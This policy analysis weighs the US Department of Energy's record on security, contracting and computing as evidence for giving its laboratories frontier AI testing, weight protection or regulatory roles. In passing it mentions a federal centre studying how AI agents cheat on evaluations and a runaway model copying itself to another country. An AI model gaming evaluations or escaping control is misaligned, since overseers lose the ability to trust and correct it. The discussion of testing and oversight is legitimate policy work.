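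### Insiders and outdated computer rules

Many of the people best placed to steal model weights would be authorized to use them. DOE set up a program in 2014 to detect insider threats at its sites. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reports that more than eight years later, DOE had still not implemented seven required measures, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from independent reviewers.

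Responsibility was again unclear. GAO recommended that DOE define what its contractors had to do (ExecutiveGov, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Help DOE Advance Insider Threat Program Implementation*). DOE's budget also had no dedicated money for the contractor-run nuclear weapons sites to carry out their part of the insider threat program, according to Defense One (2023). The DOE Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the department's central analysis office did not consistently receive information from the groups watching for insider threats at individual sites. If a laboratory noticed an employee behaving oddly and headquarters knew about a suspicious foreign contact, it's possible nobody would connect the two.

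DOE has since revised its order on insider threats, and GAO counted this as progress in April 2025. But the order alone doesn't show that the sites now have the money or share the information.

Computer security has a similar problem. In November 2024, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that more than 80 percent of 101 unclassified systems tested still followed an outdated version of the government's security standard, although the current version was over four years old. Contractors said DOE had not told them about the new requirements or had been slow to add them to their contracts. Some sites took direction from their local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer, and some dismissed requests from headquarters as "unfunded mandates."

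This is a predictable drawback of governing by contract. A regulator that planned to send model weights to a laboratory would have to put current security requirements into the contract beforehand and make sure someone paid for them.

Responsibility for security becomes weaker when contractors pass work to subcontractors. NNSA requires the contractors that run its sites to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but GAO found in 2022 that three of the seven contractors did not believe their contracts made them responsible for this. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, later listed five priority recommendations on DOE's cybersecurity, some for NNSA, according to MeriTalk. An AI testing program would also need subcontractors, for example to maintain the computers or supply specialist testers.

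These audits don't show that thieves could easily copy a model from a classified laboratory network. The 2024 tests covered unclassified systems, and a system can fall short of the latest standard and still be hard to break into. The government keeps most results about classified networks secret, so outsiders can't tell how much better protected those networks are.

### What the laboratories already have

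DOE's weapons laboratories already have a large staff with security clearances, networks cut off from the internet, and counterintelligence officers on site. Most civilian agencies would need years to build these. Some of the best evidence for these strengths comes from people who wanted much tighter security. They spoke at a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing on February 20, 2025, published as *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025).

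Paul Dabbar, who oversaw DOE's science laboratories during President Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence officers at each laboratory screen employees, foreign travel and outside contacts, and that this generally worked "quite well." Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, called DOE's intelligence office one of the best small ones in the government. The office belongs to the intelligence community, so it can learn about foreign plots that an ordinary research agency might never hear of.

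If the laboratories don't hold the weights, the AI companies still do, and OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems. DOE's failures are unusually well known because GAO, an inspector general and Congress have spent decades looking for them. A private company with fewer outside auditors would have a shorter public record of failures, even if its security were worse.

### The dispute over foreign researchers

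Senators and witnesses at the 2025 hearing agreed that China was trying to steal American research, but disagreed on how far to close the laboratories to foreign visitors. Cotton said that about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign visitors in one year were from China or Russia, and that American scientists got no similar access in return. Congress had already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from NNSA's three laboratories unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver. Dabbar wanted the same rule at all 17 DOE laboratories. He argued that DOE had gradually let the laboratories approve visits themselves, even though the hosts had an interest in allowing them.

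Geraldine Richmond, who held a job similar to Dabbar's under President Biden, defended collaboration on research that scientists intend to publish anyway. She preferred screening individuals and applying stricter controls to sensitive subjects, including AI. She noted that 60 percent of US computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates were born abroad. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, also worried about the discoveries the country would lose under a total ban.

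Anna Puglisi of the Hoover Institution, a former counterintelligence officer, took a middle position. She warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China. She also said that published papers leave out much of the practical knowledge behind them, such as which approaches failed, and that foreign governments often want to steal this knowledge.

The hearing set out positions better than it established facts. Nobody then working for DOE or the laboratories testified, the best evidence was classified, and Dabbar relied partly on what others had told him. Cotton's figure counts visitors to every laboratory, so it doesn't show how many came near sensitive work. The two sides were also fairly close in practice, since Dabbar would have allowed waivers and Richmond would have refused some visitors.

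Dabbar's approach seems right for model weights, at least for the people and computers involved in testing. Unlike a publishable physics result, the weights are worth stealing, so nobody should have access without a specific reason. Clearance rules would already limit a classified testing team almost entirely to US citizens. Banning a Chinese physicist from an accelerator at Fermi would do almost nothing to protect weights at Los Alamos, and an AI company's foreign staff could still have access to the original copy.

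Senator Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a different insider risk, which was that foreign spies can more easily recruit people in financial distress. He said the Trump administration had just laid off 1,800 DOE employees, some with high-level clearances. The committee's chairman, Mike Lee, put the number below 700, with fewer than 50 at NNSA. Many more employees left DOE later that year, and counterintelligence officers have to consider former staff as well as foreign visitors.

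### Bringing AI companies inside

Partnerships with AI companies make security harder because they connect organizations with different standards. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Washington think tank, describes the risk. Nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research does not. If companies develop AI in these less protected areas, a spy looking for commercial secrets might also learn something about nuclear work.

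Wentz argues that government officials could also mistake a break-in to steal AI secrets for an attempt to spy on nuclear systems, and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would. He thinks this risk might deter some attackers, but it could also turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis.

He expects attackers to avoid the well-defended laboratories and target their partners. A planned national platform for scientific data would connect government, companies and universities, and each new member would give attackers another way in. He recommends strict checks on who can join, and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

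The CSIS analysis is a reasonable account of the incentives, but it gives no example of a theft through a laboratory's AI partnership. Wentz also sees real benefits, such as using AI to find faults in the nuclear stockpile or to detect intrusions. How much risk a partnership adds depends mostly on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who has the weights | What testers can do | Main security worry |
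|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own servers | The company | Ask questions and study the answers | Secret test questions reach the company |
| A classified government network | The company and the laboratory | Retrain the model and examine how it works inside | An insider copies the weights |
| A laboratory's ordinary research network | The company and the laboratory | The same | Outside hackers as well as insiders |

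A classified network is clearly a safer place for a laboratory to keep model weights than an unclassified one. When Los Alamos moved its supercomputer Venado to a classified network with OpenAI's models on it, it reduced the risk from outside hackers. The move did less to reduce the risk from insiders, and the audits found DOE's insider-threat program incomplete. A laboratory may not need the weights at all for many tests of hacking skill or deception, and the safest choice then is to leave them with the company.

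### Could a laboratory judge its own partner?

Federal purchasing rules have long defined an organizational conflict of interest broadly. An organization has one if its other activities or relationships might keep it from advising the government impartially or doing the work objectively, or if they give it an unfair competitive advantage. The most obvious case is a firm that evaluates its own product. A firm may also have a conflict if it helps write requirements that it will later compete to meet, or if it learns a rival's secrets through government work.

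A federally funded research center must be free of conflicts of interest. Gallo explains that the ban on using its special access to compete with private firms applies to the center but not to its parent organization. The University of California and Battelle can therefore compete for other federal research work while they help run laboratories. In 2019, GAO found that five of the Defense Department's research centers had policies that followed the conflict rules. But those centers write studies for the military, so GAO's finding is weak evidence about a DOE laboratory with AI companies as partners.

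Suppose a laboratory's scientists use one company's model every day, and the company has given the laboratory free computing time and paid for a joint research project. A regulator then asks the laboratory whether the company's next model would help someone build a weapon.

The money may matter more to the people doing the test than to the laboratory. A gift of $40 million, the value of Google's contribution to the Genesis Mission, would be less than 1 percent of Los Alamos's annual budget. But a small AI group inside the laboratory might depend on the gift for most of its computing, and the testers would probably come from that group.

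Helping a company can also compromise a tester's independence, even if the company pays nothing. NNSA supplied the list of warning signs that Anthropic used to build its nuclear classifier. If the NNSA specialists who wrote the list later had to certify the classifier, they would partly be judging their own work. Even if they were honest, they might overlook a danger they had missed when writing the list.

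To test a company's model, the laboratory might need to see the model's weights and learn how its safeguards work, while other laboratory staff were working on a joint project with the company's rival. Even if nobody leaked anything, the company would have good reason to withhold whatever the law did not require it to hand over.

Under the general definition, this laboratory has at least a potential conflict, because its objectivity might suffer. But much would depend on DOE's judgment, because the definition sets no limit on free computing and leaves unclear whether using a company's product is enough to create a conflict. The rules have also let agencies waive conflicts when they think doing so serves the government's interest.

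DOE also has an interest in how AI companies are judged, because its Genesis Mission relies on them for models and computing, and a harsh finding about a major partner could embarrass the program. DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974, partly because critics thought one agency could not do both jobs well. DOE has also been slow to finish its own conflict-of-interest rules. It adopted an interim policy for recipients of its research awards in December 2021 but had not finished the permanent rule by November 2024, according to its Office of Inspector General.

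The closest precedent is Livermore's analysis of whether NNSA should buy the El Capitan supercomputer for the laboratory. Officials regarded that analysis as a formality. Competent staff at a laboratory could likewise assess a partner's AI model without ever seriously considering an inconvenient result.

### Why close access helps

Defenders of the partnerships can reply that a tester who doesn't work closely with a company will learn very little. Someone who can only type questions into a finished product can't easily tell whether the model gave a safe answer because it lacks the knowledge to give a harmful one or because of a safeguard that an attacker could remove. A tester who has the weights can find out by retraining the model. Developers can also explain odd results and say what they have already tried.

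NNSA's work with Anthropic supports this argument. The nuclear specialists knew which answers were dangerous and the company knew how to build the classifier, so neither could have done the job alone. Scientists who use a model every day may also notice faults that a short formal test would miss.

The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. AI companies have a stake in their own results, and a private evaluator may rely on them for its next contract. A national laboratory gets most of its money from the government and has no shares in the company it tests. According to Gallo, business leaders advising the Defense Department concluded in 2016 that research centers were sometimes a better choice than private firms, even when the firms had the skills, because of conflicts of interest and companies' confidential information.

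This is a good argument for giving testers access, but not for letting them accept gifts. A laboratory can examine a company's weights without taking its cloud credits, just as a bank inspector can read a bank's records without borrowing from it. Regular use of the company's products is harder to avoid, because DOE wants its scientists to use the best models available. Using models from several companies would at least make the laboratory less dependent on any one company.

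### What safeguards would have to show

Written policies would not be enough, since DOE had many at Y-12. To demonstrate independence, the laboratory would have to show that its testers lose nothing by reporting a bad result. They would need their own budget, preferably from the regulator, and a manager who isn't responsible for the company partnership. They would also need the right to send their findings to federal officials without the company's approval. The laboratory should disclose everything it receives from AI companies, including free computing and staff exchanges.

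A regulator could also check for bias by having a second laboratory, with no ties to the company, repeat some of the tests without seeing the first results. If the company's partner laboratory repeatedly found the company's models safer than the second laboratory did, the regulator would have a reason to move the work. Repeating nuclear tests would be expensive because few people can run them, but even occasional checks would make careless work riskier.

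On security, DOE would have to show that one named federal official could order a repair or shut the system down, which officials at Y-12 believed they couldn't do. It would also need to know who had copied or used the weights, and to confirm that the laboratory had deleted them when the test ended. The most convincing evidence would come from having skilled outsiders try to steal dummy weights. If they succeeded, DOE could fix the weakness before a company sent the real ones.

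## Whether the record carries over to frontier AI

DOE's critics usually make only part of the case against giving it AI work. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, John Barrasso of Wyoming, then the senior Republican on the committee that oversees the department, said that DOE and its laboratories had "failed to take the China threat seriously" (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, argues more broadly that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to support the Commerce Department's AI work. GAO has documented DOE's overruns for decades, but its high-risk entry on the department doesn't cover AI.

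A complete argument has to combine the audit findings with conclusions that the auditors did not draw. It needs four premises:

1. DOE's management record is poor.
2. The causes lie in its use of contractors or in how it oversees them.
3. Those causes would also affect frontier AI work.
4. Another owner would do better.

If one of these is false for a particular AI task, the argument fails for that task, though DOE might still be a bad choice for some other reason.

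### How poor the record is

DOE's record is poor on large nuclear buildings and cleanup, but much better elsewhere. The Office of Science met most of its targets in the years before GAO took it off the high-risk list. Apart from Aurora, the supercomputers that were late had much shorter delays than the uranium plant at Y-12.

Investigations that start with a complaint can make a heavily audited department seem worse than it is. GAO's 2026 figures are less open to this bias because they cover nearly all of NNSA's major construction projects with baselines, good and bad. By December 2025, NNSA had fully carried out 13 of GAO's 21 recommendations on its major projects, yet the combined overrun had more than doubled in about two years.

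Security is harder to judge because much of the evidence is secret. Barrasso complained that DOE had hired the government contractor MITRE to study counterintelligence at the laboratories, received an unclassified report in April 2023, and then classified it. Officials may have wanted to hide failures, as he suggested, but they may also have wanted to keep foreign spies from learning the laboratories' weak points.

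### Large projects elsewhere

Most very large projects go over budget, whoever owns them, which makes it harder to blame DOE's overruns on its contractors or its oversight. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, of which only 8.5 percent met both their cost and schedule targets. The average cost overrun was 238 percent for nuclear waste storage, 120 percent for nuclear power plants, 73 percent for information technology, 62 percent for buildings and 1 percent for solar power.

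These averages give every project equal weight. By the same method, NNSA's 16 projects average 30 percent over their original baselines, and the ten that have reported an overrun average 49 percent. NNSA doesn't look worse than builders elsewhere, and it looks much better than the nuclear power industry.

However, the comparison probably makes NNSA look better than it should. Flyvbjerg and Gardner measured overruns from the decision to go ahead, while NNSA sets its baselines after years of design work. The price of the Savannah River pit plant more than doubled before the plant had a baseline. Most of the 16 projects are also unfinished, so their costs can still rise. On the other hand, NNSA's overruns look larger because its figures include inflation, which the worldwide figures exclude.

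Flyvbjerg and Gardner think repetition explains much of the difference between types of project. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders improve as they go, while a nuclear plant is closer to one huge custom-made object. This could also explain why DOE is better at buying supercomputers, which are rows of identical cabinets, than at building uranium plants.

Comparisons inside DOE also suggest that the contracts are not the main cause. The Office of Science uses the same kind of contract as NNSA and has had better results. Tighter federal control isn't enough either. The Office of Naval Reactors has a reputation for strict technical supervision, but it expects its spent-fuel plant to cost 169 percent more than the baseline.

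The case against DOE's oversight is stronger. Reports showed the Y-12 project on schedule for months after officials could see it falling behind, and the difficulty of processing uranium doesn't explain that. Other owners also have late projects, but an owner who relies on bad data loses the chance to correct them.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright also blames oversight, but for the opposite reason. According to Fox News, he argued that extra safety rules deter good builders, leaving the laboratories with few bidders and higher prices. Physics Today reported that his March 2025 changes incorporated efficiency proposals from all 17 laboratory directors. Wright may well be right about ordinary offices, but his explanation fits the Y-12 plant less well, because fewer rules would not have made the contractor's reports more accurate.

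### Which problems would follow DOE into AI work

Many causes of DOE's overruns don't apply to AI testing. A laboratory can test a model without buying nuclear-grade furnaces or digging up an old weapons site. A round of testing can also take weeks instead of years, so testers can improve their methods before the next one.

In AI testing, officials would still depend on a contractor's account of its own work, and mistakes would be harder to notice than in construction, where overspending eventually shows up in the bills. If testers wrongly conclude that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, nothing may happen for years, and officials may take that as proof that the test was good.

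AI work would also bring problems that hardly appear in the construction audits. Nextgov's *Public-private partnerships need more ‘efficiency,’ Energy official says* (2025) reports that Harriet Kung, a senior DOE science official, said in June 2025 that the department's negotiations with private companies had been "too slow." Her remark is better evidence about AI partnerships than the cost of a plutonium building is, though it is only one official's opinion.

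Keeping staff is another problem. Lockwood, in *Government's role in AI*, suggests that agencies could accept constant turnover and plan for it, as DOE's supercomputing centers already do with postdoctoral researchers who later move to industry. He also suggests sabbaticals and joint appointments, which might attract people who would never take a permanent government job. However, a tester who expects to work for an AI company next year has a reason not to annoy it.

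### Commerce, Defense or a new agency

Even if DOE's problems would affect its AI work, another agency might do no better. The most obvious alternative is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the center's page on NIST's website, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, leads unclassified evaluations, and is directed to coordinate with other agencies, including DOE. The page lists hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons as the center's focus, but not nuclear weapons.

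CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and has studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations. This experience is closer to what a frontier AI regulator would need than most of the laboratories' AI work.

But the center is very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11 million and a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027, while IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. The highest current figure is about 0.3 percent of Los Alamos's budget. Public accounts of the center don't give a reliable staff count, but if each employee costs about $300,000 a year, including overhead, $10 million would pay for about 33 people.

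CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director in November.

CAISSI's independence is in doubt too. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results. By November it had stopped, according to ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Supporters think closer ties could bring the center more money and influence. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass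 AI companies. DOE's laboratories also answer to an administration that wants AI companies as partners, but their testers work for contractors, which gives them at least some distance from the White House.

Congress could fix some of this. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, has said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. With that much money and a director who stayed in the job, the center would be a serious alternative to DOE for most testing.

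The Defense Department has far more money than DOE, but its management record is no better. Its weapons buying has been on GAO's high-risk list since 1990, as long as DOE's contracts have, and its financial management has been there since 1995. In July 2024 the department estimated that its new land-based nuclear missile, Sentinel, would cost about $141 billion, 81 percent more than it had expected in 2020. Anyone who rejects DOE because of the uranium plant has similar reasons to doubt Defense.

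The Department of Defense has a strong claim to a role in computer security because it includes the National Security Agency (NSA). A Senate bill would have the NSA write a framework for protecting sensitive AI systems from theft and sabotage, according to Executive Gov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. If DOE held model weights, it would make sense for the NSA to set or at least check DOE's security rules.

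A new agency would avoid DOE's habits, but it would have no management record and would start without DOE's experience, cleared staff or classified space. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a failed Senate bill, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones (AGORA, 2024). CAISI's first few years show how easily a small new body can lose its leaders or its freedom to publish.

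FAS proposes that Commerce sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a new federally funded research center. A university or company would probably run it, so Commerce would have to learn to supervise a contractor, which DOE has done for decades with mixed results.

No other agency is clearly better than DOE at everything. A well-funded CAISI could probably handle general AI testing better, and the NSA could do better on hacking, but neither could easily replace the nuclear laboratories. The case for using another agency is strongest for regulation and weakest for testing AI for nuclear risks.

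### Applying the same tests to DOE's computing successes

DOE's supporters also generalize from its record. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Joe Manchin argued that Congress did not "need to start from scratch" because the laboratories already had the experts and the facilities. DOE had the world's two fastest supercomputers at the time. Manchin expected that building on these resources would save taxpayers money.

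If overruns at uranium plants are weak evidence about how DOE would handle AI, its successful supercomputer projects may be too. There are few recent cases, and one of the four large machines, Aurora, was about seven years late. If DOE had only a 50 percent chance of avoiding a serious delay on each project, it would still have at most one such delay in four projects about 31 percent of the time. NNSA's longer history of buying computers makes luck a less likely explanation, but outsiders know less about how the older purchases went.

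Vendors also deserve much of the credit, because they designed and built the hardware. DOE chose the machines, checked the vendors' work before paying and prepared the software. These skills are useful for hosting AI, but running a machine doesn't show that a laboratory can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

None of these projects gave DOE authority over an AI company. A supercomputer vendor has reasons to cooperate because it wants the contract and the prestige, but a developer whose model fails a safety test may go to court, lobby Congress or hand over as little information as it can.

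DOE's successes don't show that another owner would have done worse. AI companies, for example, now run much larger data centers than DOE does. DOE's computing record supports giving it a role in buying and running computers, but adds little to the case for making it a regulator.

### How quickly the work would have to happen

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

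At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The table applies the rate to several DOE projects to show how much models could change while the department worked at the pace of those projects.

| Work | Time | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| A six-week test before release | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Getting OpenAI's models onto a classified network at Los Alamos | 7 months | 4 times |
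| Bringing Lux into operation | 13 months | 12 times |
| Testing Claude and building a nuclear classifier | 16 months | 22 times |
| Average delay on an NNSA construction project | 22 months | 70 times |

The estimate of the trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If it changed by 10 percent either way, the horizons would grow by a factor of about 16 to 31 over 16 months. The horizons themselves were less certain, because one plausible error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

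The measure may still exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections that extend METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. The horizon in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

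METR's tasks are mostly about software, so its estimate doesn't show how fast models learn about nuclear weapons. A good set of questions on weapon physics might stay useful for years, while a test of whether an AI agent can plan and carry out a long project could be out of date in months. DOE would have more time if Naam is right, but a laboratory that takes a year to test a model will still produce results too late to affect the model's release.

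### Testing an unreleased model for nuclear knowledge

In July 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would have DOE use its laboratories to test the most advanced AI models for nuclear risks. It would require developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years to give the testers secure access and technical information.

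The program would include testing before public release, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Under the bill, an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapon secrets. Recognizing such data requires the laboratories' cleared specialists. Andrew Caprio, who works for Maloy, said the testing was "not putting guardrails" on AI. Lawmakers would decide later whether to add guardrails.

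Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks and DOE asks Livermore to test it. The laboratory might spend the first week getting access and checking that the system works. Nuclear specialists could spend the next two weeks asking the model questions they had written for earlier ones, and the fourth week trying to remove its safeguards. They could grade the answers in the fifth week and brief federal officials and the company in the sixth.

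This schedule is realistic only if the agreement, the computers and the questions are ready before the company calls. Kung's complaint about slow negotiations suggests that the agreement could take a long time to reach. The first installation of OpenAI's models on a classified network took about seven months, but a second model should take much less time. The laboratory would also need to keep money and staff available between tests.

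NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best evidence for this example. It shows that DOE can find the right experts and work with a developer, but the whole project took 16 months, so it doesn't show that DOE can finish a reliable test in six weeks.

To avoid a leak like that of the guard test at Y-12, the laboratory would need to keep some questions secret and replace others regularly.

NNSA's construction overruns are almost irrelevant to testing AI, for which the laboratory would need a small team and some computer time. Even if a $5 million test cost twice as much as planned, the waste would be less than a major building project loses in one bad month. The failure at Y-12 to question a contractor's reports matters more.

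Under the ATOMIC Act's slower timetable, DOE would send Congress its first report within a year and update it annually for the program's seven years. That pace is reasonable for recommending legislation, but warnings about a particular model would have to reach the developer and federal officials much sooner.

On balance, the record modestly favors DOE for this work. The main doubts concern speed and independence.

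### Building a secure data center for model weights

Building a data center to protect model weights from foreign governments would be a very different job. The site would need guards, controlled entrances, an isolated network and ways to detect an insider copying files. The government might also have to vet the construction workers and equipment suppliers. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states.

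DOE's construction record matters much more here. The department's closest match to a data center project is probably the security perimeter at Y-12, which went 66 percent over its baseline. The uranium plant is a weaker comparison because a data center has no radioactive material. But strict security rules could cause a similar problem, where few suppliers qualify and each late delivery delays everyone else.

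Suppose the building has a baseline of $400 million and DOE plans to put $1 billion of AI computers inside. The building would cost $136 million more than planned if it went over budget by 34 percent, as NNSA's major projects combined did, and $264 million more if it went over by the same percentage as the Y-12 perimeter.

The delay could cost more than the overrun. If the computers arrived on the original date and had a useful life of five years, a 22-month delay would waste about $367 million of their value. DOE could avoid most of this loss by ordering the computers only when the building was nearly ready. NNSA similarly put off some decisions on El Capitan.

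Other federal agencies have also had trouble with secure data centers. In October 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported that electrical failures at the NSA's new data center in Utah had destroyed equipment and delayed its opening by a year. The Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of the Defense Department, managed the construction, so moving a project from DOE to Defense would not guarantee a better result.

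Some evidence also favors DOE. It knows how to buy and cool large computers, it has guarded, fenced land, and its weapons laboratories already run classified networks. Building an ordinary computer hall at one of those sites might go reasonably well. Construction would be harder with more special security features, especially if officials kept adding them after work had begun.

Model weights could still be unsafe after a new AI site is built, because their security also depends on staff repairing cameras and reading access logs. The Y-12 break-in and the incomplete insider-threat program are old or indirect evidence about such a site, but they concern problems that a new building can't solve by itself.

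DOE may not need such a large building for testing. A model's weights would probably fit on a few storage drives, and testing a model takes far less computing power than training it or serving it to millions of customers. A small, well-guarded room in an existing classified computing center could be enough. DOE's record is a good reason to try this first, and to be skeptical of a laboratory that wants a big new building.

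### The evidence for each AI task

The table rates the evidence on the five tasks and splits two where the evidence differs between parts of the task. Strong evidence would come from several similar projects with public results, and DOE doesn't have that for any of the tasks.

| Task | Most relevant evidence | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for nuclear knowledge | NNSA's work with Anthropic; secret knowledge and cleared staff | For DOE | Moderate |
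| Testing for other dangers | AI security research at Oak Ridge; Livermore's testbed for power companies | Slightly for DOE | Weak |
| Protecting model weights | Clearances and classified networks, against the Y-12 break-in and gaps in insider-threat and computer security | Mixed, leaning against DOE | Moderate |
| Buying and running computers | Frontier, El Capitan and Lux, against Aurora's long delay | For DOE | Moderate |
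| Building a highly secure data center | NNSA's construction overruns, especially the Y-12 perimeter | Against DOE | Moderate |
| Setting and enforcing rules | Limits on contractors' powers, staff losses and slow appliance standards | Against DOE | Weak to moderate |
| Responding to incidents | Nuclear emergency teams, against late warnings about the uranium plant | Unclear | Weak |

Most of the evidence on DOE's rulemaking comes from outside the laboratories. DOE has some experience regulating private companies, because it sets energy efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and can fine manufacturers that violate them. In 2007 GAO found that DOE had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due for these standards, some by many years. DOE later worked through the backlog under a court-supervised schedule. Although this case is old and concerns household appliances, it is more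 relevant to AI rules than the cost of a uranium plant, because DOE had to make technical decisions that companies might oppose.

Incident response is the hardest task to judge. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents. DOE's nuclear emergency teams know how to work quickly with secret information, but they search for radioactive material, whereas an AI model could copy itself to another country in minutes. DOE also has no power to order a private company to shut down its model. A bipartisan House bill would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). DOE's specialists could still advise on whether a stolen or runaway model contains useful information about nuclear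 weapons.
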